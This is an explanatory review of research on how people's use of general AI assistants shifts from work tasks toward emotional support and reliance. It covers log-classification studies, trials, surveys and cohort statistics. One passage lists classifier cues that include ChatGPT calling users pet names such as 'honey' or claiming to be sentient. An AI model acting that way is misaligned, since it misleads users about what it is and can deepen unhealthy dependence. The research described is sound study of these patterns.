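# From work tasks to emotional reliance: how people's use of general AI assistants changes over time

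## What is meant by a drift from work to emotional reliance

General assistants are chatbots that companies offer for any purpose. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google and Copilot from Microsoft. Their makers built them mainly for tasks such as writing, coding and finding information, but many people also talk to them about private decisions and bad moods, and some use them simply for company. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, by contrast, are sold for friendship, romance or role-play. People who install a companion app have chosen that sort of conversation in advance, whereas people who use a general assistant may start with a work task, such as a spreadsheet, and come to it later.

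Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to help her write a tense email to a colleague who presented her work as his own. While explaining the background, she mentions that it hurt. ChatGPT replies with a draft and a line or two of sympathy. The next week she comes back, this time only to talk about the colleague.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how comfort can arise as a by-product of a task with the examples of a worker's tense email, an apology text after a fight with a partner, and a list of questions for a doctor. In each case, the user asks for text and may also get reassurance. To describe how far the woman's use has moved, we need names for the kinds of use it can move between.

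### The ladder of uses

| Use | What the user is after | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Work task | Help with something the job requires | "Make this firmer but keep it polite" |
| Other practical task | Help with a chore or question outside work | Ideas for her sister's birthday present |
| Personal guidance | A view on what she should do in her own life | "Should I report him or let it go?" |
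| Emotional support | Comfort, validation or help with feelings, whether or not she asked for it | The sympathetic line under the draft |
| Companionship | The assistant's company, with no task or question to settle | Chatting about her day before bed |
| Emotional reliance | Comfort or help in managing feelings, again and again | Opening the chat after every bad meeting |
| Emotional overreliance | Reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces her autonomy | She has stopped confiding in her sister and cannot answer the colleague without checking first |

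The ladder is a convenient way to describe these uses, but people don't have to move up it in order. Many will ask for guidance one day and return to work tasks the next. Personal guidance also need not be emotional. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) defines it as people asking what they specifically should do in their personal lives, and excludes requests for objective information or general opinions. The subjects range from relationships to law and money, and a question about paying off a credit card may involve little emotion.

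The terms from work task to companionship describe what happens in a conversation, while reliance and overreliance describe a pattern over weeks. Some of the evidence for overreliance also lies outside the chat, such as whether the user still calls their sister. A single transcript can therefore suggest reliance or overreliance but cannot establish either.

Studies of conversation logs often use a broader term, affective use, for conversations with an emotional or psychological motive, but each study defines it differently. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) counts interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic or sexual role-play, so its affective category includes a good deal of personal guidance as well as emotional support. Because these categories overlap in practice, Anthropic allowed a conversation to have several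 labels. Its *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) gives the example of a thread about trouble at work that mixes advice on handling a colleague, career coaching and possible burnout.

### Reliance is not harm by definition

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as how far a person looks to an AI for comfort and for help in steadying their feelings, and states that it is "not inherently problematic". People rely on friends, diaries and walks in much the same way. The paper is about companion apps, but the definition also applies to general assistants.

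Overreliance is harder to define for emotional support than for the decision aids studied in older research. A person over-relies on a decision aid by accepting a wrong answer, which a researcher can check, but comfort has no correct answer to check against. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a limit based on intensity alone would require someone to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. They look instead for certain qualities: trouble breaking off, deferring to the system on important judgments, and putting the relationship with the AI ahead of relationships with people.

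They also distinguish overreliance from relational harm, their term for adverse consequences that arise within or through the relationship. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contrasts healthy engagement with concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. In that example, the damage is part of the definition. This is sensible for a company deciding when its model should respond differently, but a researcher who adopted it could not ask whether overreliance leads to damage, because every case would already include some.

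*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how assistants may disempower their users, lists behaviors that do not count as dependency. These include very long conversations and calling the assistant "buddy". Extended emotional processing does not count either, as long as the user keeps other sources of support and functions normally. By that standard, the woman with the difficult colleague could write to ChatGPT every evening for a month without being dependent on it.

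### Four changes that share a name

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users and one in ten of their messages is personal. Another 1,000 people join, and four in ten of their messages are personal. If everyone writes equally often, the personal share of all messages rises from 10% to 25%, even though nobody has changed their habits. A company can detect this change in the mix of messages by drawing random samples at intervals, but it can't identify the cause from the samples alone. The personal share can also stay flat while every earlier user confides more, if enough new customers use the assistant for office work.

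Most people use "drift" to mean a change in one person's use over months. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, call this relational drift, a term they take from a 2026 paper by Wei. The assistant gradually goes from being a tool to being an adviser or confidant, and people in interviews often say they noticed the change only afterwards. To observe it in logs, researchers need linked accounts, which let them connect this month's messages with those the same account sent half a year ago. They often group accounts into cohorts of users who started in the same period. If the people who only wanted help with work give up early, those who remain will look more personal as a group even if none of them has changed, so the comparison has to cover the same people at both ends. An account may also capture only part of a person's use. If someone takes her personal conversations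 to another app, her use will look businesslike in the first company's data.

Change can also happen within one conversation, as when a user goes from drafting an email to talking about being hurt. Seeing this change requires reading the whole transcript in order, because a single label for the conversation hides it. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic classified conversations that covered several subjects by the most prominent one, which works for counting subjects but doesn't show a shift between them. To study emotional tone, Anthropic compared a user's first three messages with their last three, in conversations where the user wrote at least six. This comparison is biased, as the company acknowledges. People tend to state their problem at the start, so the opening may sound gloomier than the end whether or not the conversation helped.

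Finally, a person's preference between human and machine support can change. Logs do not record this preference, so researchers have to ask the same people the same question at least twice. In the four-week study that Shi and colleagues discuss, participants said at the beginning and the end whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. These answers may not match what people later do. A change in use also does not imply a change in preference. For example, a user whose closest friend has moved abroad may talk to an assistant more often without liking it any better than before.

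The woman's case can involve three of these changes. Her email thread changed as it went on, her use changed when she came back, and her preference changed too if she would now rather tell ChatGPT than her sister. Her shift might not be visible in the overall mix of messages, particularly if thousands of programmers signed up that week.

### The kinds of evidence

Most large-scale figures in this field come from automated log classification. A company gives a language model each transcript with a fixed question, then counts the answers. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified messages by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT*, for example. The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Anthropic, which published its prompts, asked the model whether each conversation was primarily for generating content, and gave work documents and cover letters among the examples. It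 removed the conversations that got a yes before it looked for affective ones. A conversation about a tense email could therefore be removed at that step, even if the user also expressed hurt feelings.

Classifiers also make mistakes. When human raters labelled 100 conversations to check Anthropic's classifier, its labels for the type of affective conversation matched theirs 84.3% of the time. Errors matter most when the behaviour being measured is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 shows a worrying attachment, a classifier that catches every such case but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 1,000 conversations correctly and 9,990 by mistake in a sample of one million. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing this problem to medical testing for rare diseases. Even a perfect classifier would read only text, so it could not establish how users felt, what they did afterwards or whom they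 would have asked instead.

In a survey, researchers can ask a sample of people about every product they use and their reasons for using it. The answers depend on people's memory and their willingness to admit things. A survey done once also covers only one point in time, so if it finds that lonely people use chatbots more, it can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

Interviews and diaries give more detail about fewer people. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 adults in the United States, and eight people kept a diary for four weeks, recording what they used a chatbot for and why soon after each use. Studies like this can describe how a habit forms in the user's own terms, but they cannot establish how common it is. The researchers also deliberately recruited people who already used chatbots for their mental or emotional health at least once a week.

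A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference between them points to what the researchers varied. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a 28-day trial, completed by 981 people, in which participants were to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or free conversation. This design can compare voice with text, but it can't isolate the effect of using a chatbot, because every group used one and a change that everyone shared might come from something else, such as the season. Participants also chose how long to continue past five minutes, so any link between heavy use and a bad outcome is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised.

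A follow-up study surveys the same people again later. For *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 adults a year after they had reported their reasons for using AI. The study therefore measured people's reasons before it measured problematic use, which a single survey cannot do. A third factor could still have caused both, and people who answer a second survey may differ from those who don't. The study also measured problematic use only at the end, so we cannot tell from its data whether that use had increased.

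### What the questionnaires measure

Three outcomes recur in the trials and follow-ups. Researchers measure all of them by asking people how far they agree with statements or how often something applies to them. The scores are averages or sums of the answers, not diagnoses.

Loneliness is the feeling of being isolated. Fang and colleagues measured it with an eight-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire with statements such as "I lack companionship". They measured contact with family and friends separately, because a person can see people every day and still be lonely.

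In their trial, emotional dependence means distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. They measured it by adapting a scale for dependence on other people. Newer scales refer to AI directly. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), for example, includes the item "I feel this AI plays an indispensable role in my emotional life." Scores from different scales are not interchangeable, even when the papers use the same word for what they measure.

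Problematic use is use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with other parts of life. The scales that measure it come from questionnaires on internet, smartphone and gaming problems, which borrowed from the criteria for addiction. A typical item in the version that Suh and colleagues used is "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use of AI conversational agents." Problematic use doesn't require affection for the assistant, so someone who stays up until three every night coding with Claude could score high on it and low on emotional dependence.

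Researchers still argue over these instruments, and *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that existing dependence measures do not match young adults' own accounts of whether they are dependent. The ten items that Suh and colleagues used also do not fully separate reliance from harm, because one is about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is very nearly the definition of emotional reliance. A person who strongly agrees with that item and strongly disagrees with the other nine scores 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.0 for someone who strongly disagrees with all ten. That small difference counts as problematic use whether or not anything in the person's life has gone wrong.

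## The fall in the work share of consumer chatbot use

The best-known evidence that people are moving away from work tasks comes from OpenAI's traffic. Chatterji and colleagues estimated how many of the daily messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts related to a job.

| Messages per day (millions) | June 2024 | June 2025 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 (47%) | 716 (27%) | 3.4 |
| Non-work | 238 (53%) | 1,911 (73%) | 8.0 |
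| Total | 451 | 2,627 | 5.8 |

Work use of ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but work's share of total use fell by 20 percentage points because non-work use grew eightfold.

### What counts as work

Chatterji and colleagues estimated the split between work and non-work messages from a sample of about 1.1 million messages, one from each of a random set of conversations on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. They excluded people who had opted out of model training, users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Excluding the opt-outs could bias the estimate in either direction, since people with company secrets and people with private troubles both have reasons to opt out.

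Software stripped out personal details, and a language model then read each message along with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation. No researcher read the messages. Using a prompt that OpenAI has published, the model judged whether the last message seemed likely to relate to "doing some work/employment". The prompt's example of a work message is a request to rewrite an HR complaint, and its example of a non-work message is a question about whether ice reduces pimples.

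The classifier counts only messages related to employment as work, so schoolwork such as calculus homework counts as non-work. Tutoring or teaching makes up about a tenth of all messages to ChatGPT. The classification also doesn't depend on emotional content, so a request to make a tense email to a colleague firmer counts as work even if the user adds that she cried.

The researchers checked the labels against human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free third-party chatbot whose users had agreed to share them. This is a reasonable test of the prompt, but WildChat users may not resemble ordinary ChatGPT customers. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classified 37,845 Australian WildChat conversations and found that 61.1% were related to work. In samples of 8,000 from other countries, the share ranged from 40.9% for the United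 Kingdom to 83.8% for China. The paper's definition of work includes academic and "productivity-oriented" activity, which may explain some of the gap with OpenAI's figures.

### Old users and new ones

With cohorts, analysts can estimate how much of the fall comes from existing users and how much from new arrivals. Let *w* be the fraction of all messages that come from one cohort, and *s* the work share of that cohort's messages. The overall work share, *S*, is the sum of *w* × *s* over all cohorts. Between two dates it changes by

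Δ*S* = Σ (average *w* × change in *s*) + Σ (average *s* × change in *w*)

where each average is the mean of the cohort's values on the two dates. The first sum is the within-cohort part, which comes from changes in the cohorts' own work shares. The second is the part due to the changing mix of cohorts.

Here is an example with invented cohorts, chosen so that the overall shares match the real ones.

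| | Messages, June 2024 | Work share | Messages, June 2025 | Work share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cohort | 80 | 50% | 240 | 30% |
| Late cohort | 20 | 35% | 360 | 25% |
| Everyone | 100 | 47% | 600 | 27% |

The early cohort's fraction of all messages drops from 0.8 to 0.4, while the late cohort's rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The within-cohort part is 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × (−10), or −16 points. The mix part is 40 × (−0.4) + 30 × 0.4, or −4 points. Changes within the cohorts therefore account for four-fifths of the 20-point fall, although the late cohort sends most of the messages by the end.

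Chatterji and colleagues attribute the fall in the work share primarily to changing use within cohorts, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use. Newcomers also contributed to the fall. According to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economist's blog post on the paper, non-work messages make up a somewhat larger share of later cohorts' use than of earlier cohorts', but the gaps are small and non-work messages are the majority in every cohort.

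The formula needs a rule for new cohorts, because someone who signed up in December 2024 has no work share for June 2024. If the analyst counts the whole difference between new and older users as mix, that includes any change in the new users' habits between December and the following June, which understates the within-cohort part. Doing the calculation month by month and adding up the results reduces this error.

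A bigger difficulty is that a cohort's work share can fall even if none of its members changes their own mix of uses. Suppose a cohort has two members, one sending ten work messages a day and the other ten personal ones. If the second person starts sending thirty personal messages a day, the cohort's work share drops from 50% to 25%. The cohort result does make it unlikely that new sign-ups explain most of the fall, but it doesn't show how many individuals changed their mix.

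Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 online gig workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT records, a total of 202,590 conversations between December 2022 and February 2026. In India, Nigeria and Pakistan, the split between work and non-work use has barely moved since mid-2024, although OpenAI's global work share fell substantially over the same period. In the Brazilian sample, the work share fell from nearly half in early 2023 to about a fifth.

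The same people still changed how they talked to ChatGPT. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted conversations into asking (for information or advice), doing (having the model produce something) and expressing (sharing emotions, statements or reflections). For 449 users, they compared the first three active months with the last three, a median of 20 months apart. The expressing share rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of users. Asking fell by 10.6 points and doing by 3.0. Groups that started at different times changed in parallel, so the arrival of newer users doesn't explain the rise.

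These histories are better evidence of individual change than any cohort chart, but they leave out people who tried ChatGPT and stopped, because everyone in the sample was still using it when the researchers recruited them. The "expressing" conversations are also less intimate than they sound. One of the researchers read 100 of them from each country and found that nearly all asked for information or advice, or for a task to be done. A Nigerian user, for instance, described paying an online seller who then went silent, and asked what to do. The histories do show that the work share is a poor measure of how personal conversations have become, since one can stay flat while the other changes a good deal.

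### The series since mid-2025

OpenAI now publishes regular figures under the name Signals. The 26 October 2026 edition, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. The first release, in February 2026, used 100,000 messages a month and the same prompts as the 2025 paper.

However, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, Signals samples directly from all messages, whereas the paper's method was to sample conversations and then pick one message from each. A conversation of 40 messages is now twenty times as likely to contribute a message as a conversation of two, but the two were equally likely to under the paper's method. As a result, the two sets of figures don't match.

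In a comparison published in September 2026, Ma and colleagues took shares of 37.3% for work and 7.5% for self-expression from Signals, without saying which month the figures describe. The work share is higher than the paper's 27% for June 2025, but this probably doesn't reflect a recovery in work use. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports a steady decline in work-related messaging within the Signals series itself from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that the balance between work and non-work use continued in line with past trends in the first quarter of 2026. The work share may be higher simply because work conversations run longer and so count for more under the new method. The self-expression figure needs similar care, because that category combines greetings, chitchat, games and role-play with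 relationships and personal reflection.

Changes in users' ages don't easily explain the continuing fall in the work share. In the 2025 paper, about 23% of messages from users under 26 were about work, and the share rose with age. OpenAI has since reported that people over 35 send a growing share of messages. Other things being equal, that should have raised the work share.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also offers limited evidence of how new users' behavior changes, based on a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it can't fall, and a single test of image generation in November still counts in May. Even so, people who try more things have more occasions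 to bring up something personal, and the pattern fits the within-cohort growth that the 2025 paper found.

### "From asking to doing"

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) describes a technology "moving beyond answers and into action", and reports that requests to carry out a task or make something are more than twice as common in work use as in private use. A shift towards such requests seems to conflict with the fall in the work share.

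The main statistic compares work with private life and does not measure change over time. Outside work, asking is still the largest category. The 2025 paper had already found much the same contrast. About 56% of work messages were requests to do something, compared with 34.6% of all messages in July 2025. Work messages made up 27% of the total, which implies that about 27% of non-work messages were such requests, roughly half the rate at work.

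If those two rates had stayed fixed, the fall in the work share from 47% to 27% would still have cut "doing" from about 40% of all messages to about 35%. So people may well hand over more tasks at work while tasks become a smaller part of consumer use. New features also make the two trends harder to separate. OpenAI reports that multimedia is the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages, and a request for a cartoon of the family dog counts as both "doing" and "non-work".

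### Copilot by device and hour

Microsoft's logs allow a rough check for the same fall in a different assistant. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 144,000 conversations a day with the consumer version of Copilot from January to September 2025, 37.5 million in all. Classifiers labelled each conversation by topic, such as health or programming, and separately by intent, such as searching or getting advice.

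The results differed by device. On phones, health and fitness was the top topic at every hour and in every month. On desktop computers, work and career ranked first between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and technology ranked first at other times. Religion and philosophy ranked higher late at night, and conversations about relationships spiked on Valentine's Day. This suggests that the same assistant can be a work tool on a desktop computer and have more personal uses on a phone.

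Over the nine months, programming declined the most as a topic, while society, culture and history grew the most. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also describe a rise in advice-seeking, which they interpret as a sign of growing trust in Copilot. Advice was the second most common intent overall, after searching. The monthly top tens include health advice on phones, and advice on work and on personal growth and wellness on desktops. They call the phone version of Copilot a confidant.

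The rankings only weakly support that word. They show the order of topics, not their size, so a topic can rise because others shrank. Microsoft's advice label covers feedback and brainstorming as well as emotional support. The paper attributes the drift towards social topics to both broader habits among existing users and the arrival of less technical users, but measures neither.

### Did the work move elsewhere?

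The work share may also have fallen because people moved their work to other products. Signals leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI warns that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. Axios notes that people who used their own accounts for work often persuaded their companies to buy enterprise ones. An employee who switches may keep using the old account for personal questions. The work share of that account and its cohort then falls, even though the employee is asking for the same things as before.

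Some work use has surely moved to other tools. In the 2025 paper, technical help fell from 18% of work messages to just over 10% in the year to July 2025, and OpenAI says that technical work is probably moving to Codex. People also use workplace assistants very differently from consumer ones. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat, found that just over 2% of prompts were informal exchange or entertainment.

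But migration can't account for most of the fall up to June 2025. By then, people were sending 1,911 million non-work messages and 716 million work messages a day from ChatGPT's consumer accounts. Work would have needed about 1,700 million messages a day to keep its 47% share, so migration could explain the whole fall only if roughly a billion work messages a day had gone elsewhere, more than the number that stayed. Migration also doesn't explain why non-work messages grew eightfold. It may matter more for the later figures, as coding tools have spread, but Signals publishes shares rather than message counts, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this calculation for them.

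### Non-work is mostly not emotional

A larger problem with using these figures as evidence of emotional reliance is that many non-work messages are requests for practical help or information. In the Signals data that Ma and colleagues used, practical guidance, which covers tutoring, how-to advice, creative ideas, and health and fitness, made up 31.3% of non-work messages, while self-expression made up 11.0%. Another large category, seeking information, covers facts, products and recipes, so asking ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken or which running shoes to buy counts as non-work use. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of all messages.

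## How much of the conversation is emotional, according to the logs

Some commentators treat the 1.9% as evidence that few people confide in ChatGPT. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* calls it a myth that AI is becoming a therapist and companion. It cites the 1.9%, along with the 0.4% of messages for games and role-play, and concludes that most users treat ChatGPT as a tool.

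The share of messages that are personal doesn't measure how many users send them. If everyone sends 50 messages a week and one of them is about a private worry, only 2% of messages are personal, yet every user confides in ChatGPT every week. The share is also 2% if one user in fifty sends only personal messages and the others send none. Even 1.9% is about 50 million messages a day at the volume of June 2025.

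### Three figures for ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues had a language model classify each message by topic and, separately, by the user's intent. For the topic, the model chose one of 24 labels based on what the user wanted from ChatGPT. It labeled 1.9% of messages "relationships and personal reflection" and 0.4% "games and role-play." Because each message gets only one topic label, a request to polish a tense email counts as editing, and a question about panic attacks may count as health and self-care.

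OpenAI sorted messages by intent into asking, doing and expressing. Its published prompt defines expressing only as the user wanting neither information nor a task done. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts expressing at 11% of use and says that it usually involves personal reflection, exploration and play. Under the prompt's definition, however, the 11% also includes messages with no emotional content, such as "thanks, that worked". It leaves out some very personal ones, such as "Should I leave my husband?", which counts as asking because the user wants advice.

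The 11% for expressing is the share of all messages with that intent. The 11.0% that Ma and colleagues reported for self-expression is the share of non-work messages on that topic, so the match between the two figures is a coincidence.

The 1.9% figure is the closest of these to a measure of emotional support. But it can include an unemotional question about whom to invite to a wedding, and it leaves out distressed messages that the model classifies under another topic.

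### Why 2.9% and 6% are not a trend for Claude

Anthropic's 2025 study counted conversations instead of messages, starting with 4,459,238 from Free and Pro accounts between 6 and 18 April that year. Anthropic removed content-creation conversations and had a model classify each of the rest as one or more of six affective types, or as "other". It kept role-play conversations only if the user had written at least four messages. This left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample.

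Most of these conversations were about interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Romantic and sexual role-play made up less than 0.1%, which Anthropic says reflects Claude's training to discourage it. A majority of the companionship conversations were also labeled as interpersonal advice.

For its 2026 study, Anthropic drew 1 million conversations from March and April and filtered them for unique users, leaving roughly 639,000. Users sought personal guidance in about 6% of those, or 37,657. Multiplying each domain's share of the guidance conversations by 6% gives its share of all conversations.

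| Domain | Share of guidance conversations | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% | 1.6% |
| Professional and career | 26% | 1.6% |
| Relationships | 12% | 0.7% |
| Personal finance | 11% | 0.7% |
| Everything else | 24% | 1.4% |

Guidance on relationships therefore accounts for about one conversation in 140. The "everything else" row includes parenting, personal development, legal matters, ethics and spirituality, and some of these topics can be just as emotional.

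The two studies of Claude counted different kinds of conversation, so their figures don't show whether emotional use rose or fell over the year. The 2025 study classed 2.9% of conversations as affective. The later study's 6% covers guidance, including decisions about medication, job offers and credit card debt, many of which would not have counted as affective in 2025. Excluding health, career and finance leaves about 2.2% of conversations, which would suggest a fall, but that comparison is no better because the 2025 categories included some career coaching, as well as people who wanted comfort and had no decision to make.

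The filter for unique users also changes the result. Suppose a sample contains 400 conversations from 100 programmers, four each, and 100 conversations from 100 other people, 30 of whom want personal guidance. Guidance makes up 30 of the 500 conversations, or 6%. If the analyst keeps one conversation per person, guidance makes up 30 of 200, or 15%, even though people's behavior is the same. Anthropic's filter removed about 361,000 of the million conversations in 2026. The company applied no such filter in 2025, and it has not published the 2026 guidance share without the filter. The two studies also used different models to classify conversations.

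The table compares the definitions using three messages from the woman whose colleague took credit for her work. It shows how each measure would probably classify each message if she sent it in a new conversation.

| Measure | Share | "Make this email to him firmer. What he did really hurt." | "Should I report him or let it go?" | "I still feel awful about it." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages | No | Perhaps | Yes |
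| ChatGPT: expressing | 11% of messages | No | No | Yes |
| Claude 2025: affective | 2.9% of conversations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 2026: personal guidance | 6% of conversations | No | Yes | No |

### Feelings inside task messages, and other errors

The four measures would probably all leave out the first message, because its main purpose is to get an email written. This is a serious gap in studying a drift from work to emotional reliance, which may begin in messages like that one.

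Anthropic partly checked what its 2025 categories missed by having a model separately judge whether each of 116,015 conversations, excluding content creation, was emotionally significant to the user. Of the conversations judged significant, 86% also belonged to at least one affective type. The other 14% often involved medical information, dream interpretation or poetry analysis, which Anthropic had deliberately excluded. Adding these conversations would raise the affective share from 2.9% to at most 3.4%.

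However, this check could not detect feelings in drafting requests, because the sample excluded those requests. Human raters agreed with the content-creation filter on 93.9% of conversations, which suggests that the filter recognises drafting well. That figure doesn't measure how often people are upset when they ask for a draft.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 300 people who had requested their records from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated them. More than half of the conversations about drafting emails contained personal data, as did more than half of those about job searches. These figures don't measure how much of the conversation was emotional, because personal data includes details such as a colleague's name.

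Wrongly flagged conversations, on the other hand, could have inflated the 2.9%. Suppose Anthropic's 2025 classifier caught every affective conversation but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others. The true share would then be about 1.9%, and about a third of the flagged conversations would be errors. If it flagged nothing wrongly but missed a fifth of the affective conversations, the true share would be about 3.6%. The published agreement rates come from conversations users chose to share with Anthropic, for example by submitting feedback, and they don't show which kind of error is more common in ordinary traffic.

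The wording of the question given to the model can also cause errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will report one, however minor. It recommends always including an option such as "nothing notable". Anthropic's own 2025 prompt included "other" for this purpose.

### Emotional cues among heavy voice users

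Researchers have to link conversations to accounts to learn how emotional use is spread across people. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that also included the 28-day trial. OpenAI's researchers analyzed the logs.

The researchers wrote 25 questions for a language model to answer about a conversation. Five are broad and cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. The other twenty are about specific cues, such as a user seeking comfort or saying that ChatGPT is easier to talk to than friends. Some of these are about the assistant's behavior, such as whether it calls the user "honey" or claims to be sentient. The model answers a specific question only if it has answered yes to a related broad one. This saves computation because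 most conversations have little emotional content, but it can miss cues when the model wrongly answers no to the broad question.

A cue can appear in a conversation that has another purpose, so in principle the method can detect distress that someone expresses during a task, which a single topic label would miss.

The study has several samples, which are easy to confuse:

| Part of the study | Size |
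|---|---|
| Preliminary comparison of text and voice | 398,707 conversations |
| Main log analysis | More than 3 million conversations |
| Survey | 4,076 responses |
| Heavy users followed over time | About 6,000 people |
| Users with both survey answers and classified logs | About 400 people |

Phang and colleagues also mention roughly 36 million classifications. That is the number of answers the model gave, or about 12 per conversation.

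The main analysis covers only conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, a feature that lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. In the preliminary comparison, most cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text, so the main analysis's rates would be too high for typed messages. Phang and colleagues think people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice, because they found no clear increase in users' emotional cues when the trial assigned voice at random.

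Anyone who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day counted as a "power user" from then on. The control group was a random selection of people who used the feature. Power users showed every cue more often than the control group, and some cues more than twice as often.

The survey found smaller differences. Of the 4,076 responses, 2,333 came from controls and 1,743 from power users. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend or found it more comfortable than talking face to face. The respondents may not represent either group well, because they chose to answer a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. Their answers are still a useful check on the classifiers. Among the roughly 400 people with both survey answers and classifier results, those who called ChatGPT a friend tended to show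 emotional cues in a larger share of their conversations.

Phang and colleagues measured how concentrated the cues were among the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke English in more than 80% of their conversations. For each classifier, they ranked these users by the share of their conversations that it flagged. On most classifiers, most users had fewer than 1% of their conversations flagged, if any. The top tenth had conversations flagged regularly, and a few people had more than half flagged.

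This is the best evidence that a small group of people use ChatGPT very emotionally even though the average is low. It is more striking because everyone in the ranking was already a heavy user. But the researchers ranked people separately for each classifier, so the 10% who most often sought support may not be the same people as the 10% whom ChatGPT most often called by a pet name.

The length of conversations may exaggerate the concentration. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and one flag is enough to mark the whole conversation, it will mark about 5% of five-message conversations by mistake and about half of those with 70 messages. Phang and colleagues tried a correction on the conversations from their trial, where the model had judged messages one at a time. It replaces the yes-or-no mark with the chance that a random draw of *K* messages would include at least one flagged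 message:

score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here *N* is the number of messages, *m* is the number flagged, and C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages from *N*. With *K* = 10, a 40-message conversation with one flagged message scores 0.25 instead of 1. The correction lowered the scores of the heaviest users relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern remained. The correction doesn't carry over directly to the main log analysis, because the model judged each conversation as a whole in that analysis.

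### Whether one person's use becomes more emotional

Phang and colleagues followed the power users over three months. For each user and each classifier, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that showed the cue, then fitted a straight line to those daily shares. An upward slope means the cue became more common. They included only users with at least 14 days of use, roughly half of the group. Most slopes were flat or downward, but a small number of users showed increases.

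These results are evidence against a general rise in emotional use among heavy users, at least over three months. However, the study could easily have missed a rise that happened before tracking began. People entered the group only once they had a day of very heavy use, so if someone had shifted from work tasks to personal conversations over the previous six months, their conversations would already be personal on the first day of tracking. Use may also fall naturally after an unusually intense day.

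The increases are hard to interpret too. A line fitted to 14 days of noisy data will slope upwards for some people even if their habits haven't changed. Even where the change was real, Phang and colleagues could not tell whether it came from ChatGPT's behaviour or from something in the person's life, such as a divorce.

The donated histories cover a much longer period. Karnam and colleagues recruited people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and analysed about 756,000 exchanges from January 2023 to October 2025. A model labelled each exchange by whether the person was using ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion.

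Companion exchanges made up 5.7% of the average participant's exchanges in May 2024 and 9.1% by mid-2025. Over the same period, the proportion of participants with at least one companion exchange in a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%. Occasional companion-like use was therefore common in this sample, though it was a small part of what most people did.

The heaviest users probably had a larger share of companion exchanges. When all exchanges are pooled, 14.2% were companion exchanges, well above the average participant's share at either date, and pooling gives more weight to people who write more. This fits the concentration that Phang and colleagues found.

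There are two reasons to be cautious about the rise. Participants began using ChatGPT at different times, so the monthly averages cover a changing group of people. The sample also leaves out people who had stopped using ChatGPT, as do the gig workers' histories.

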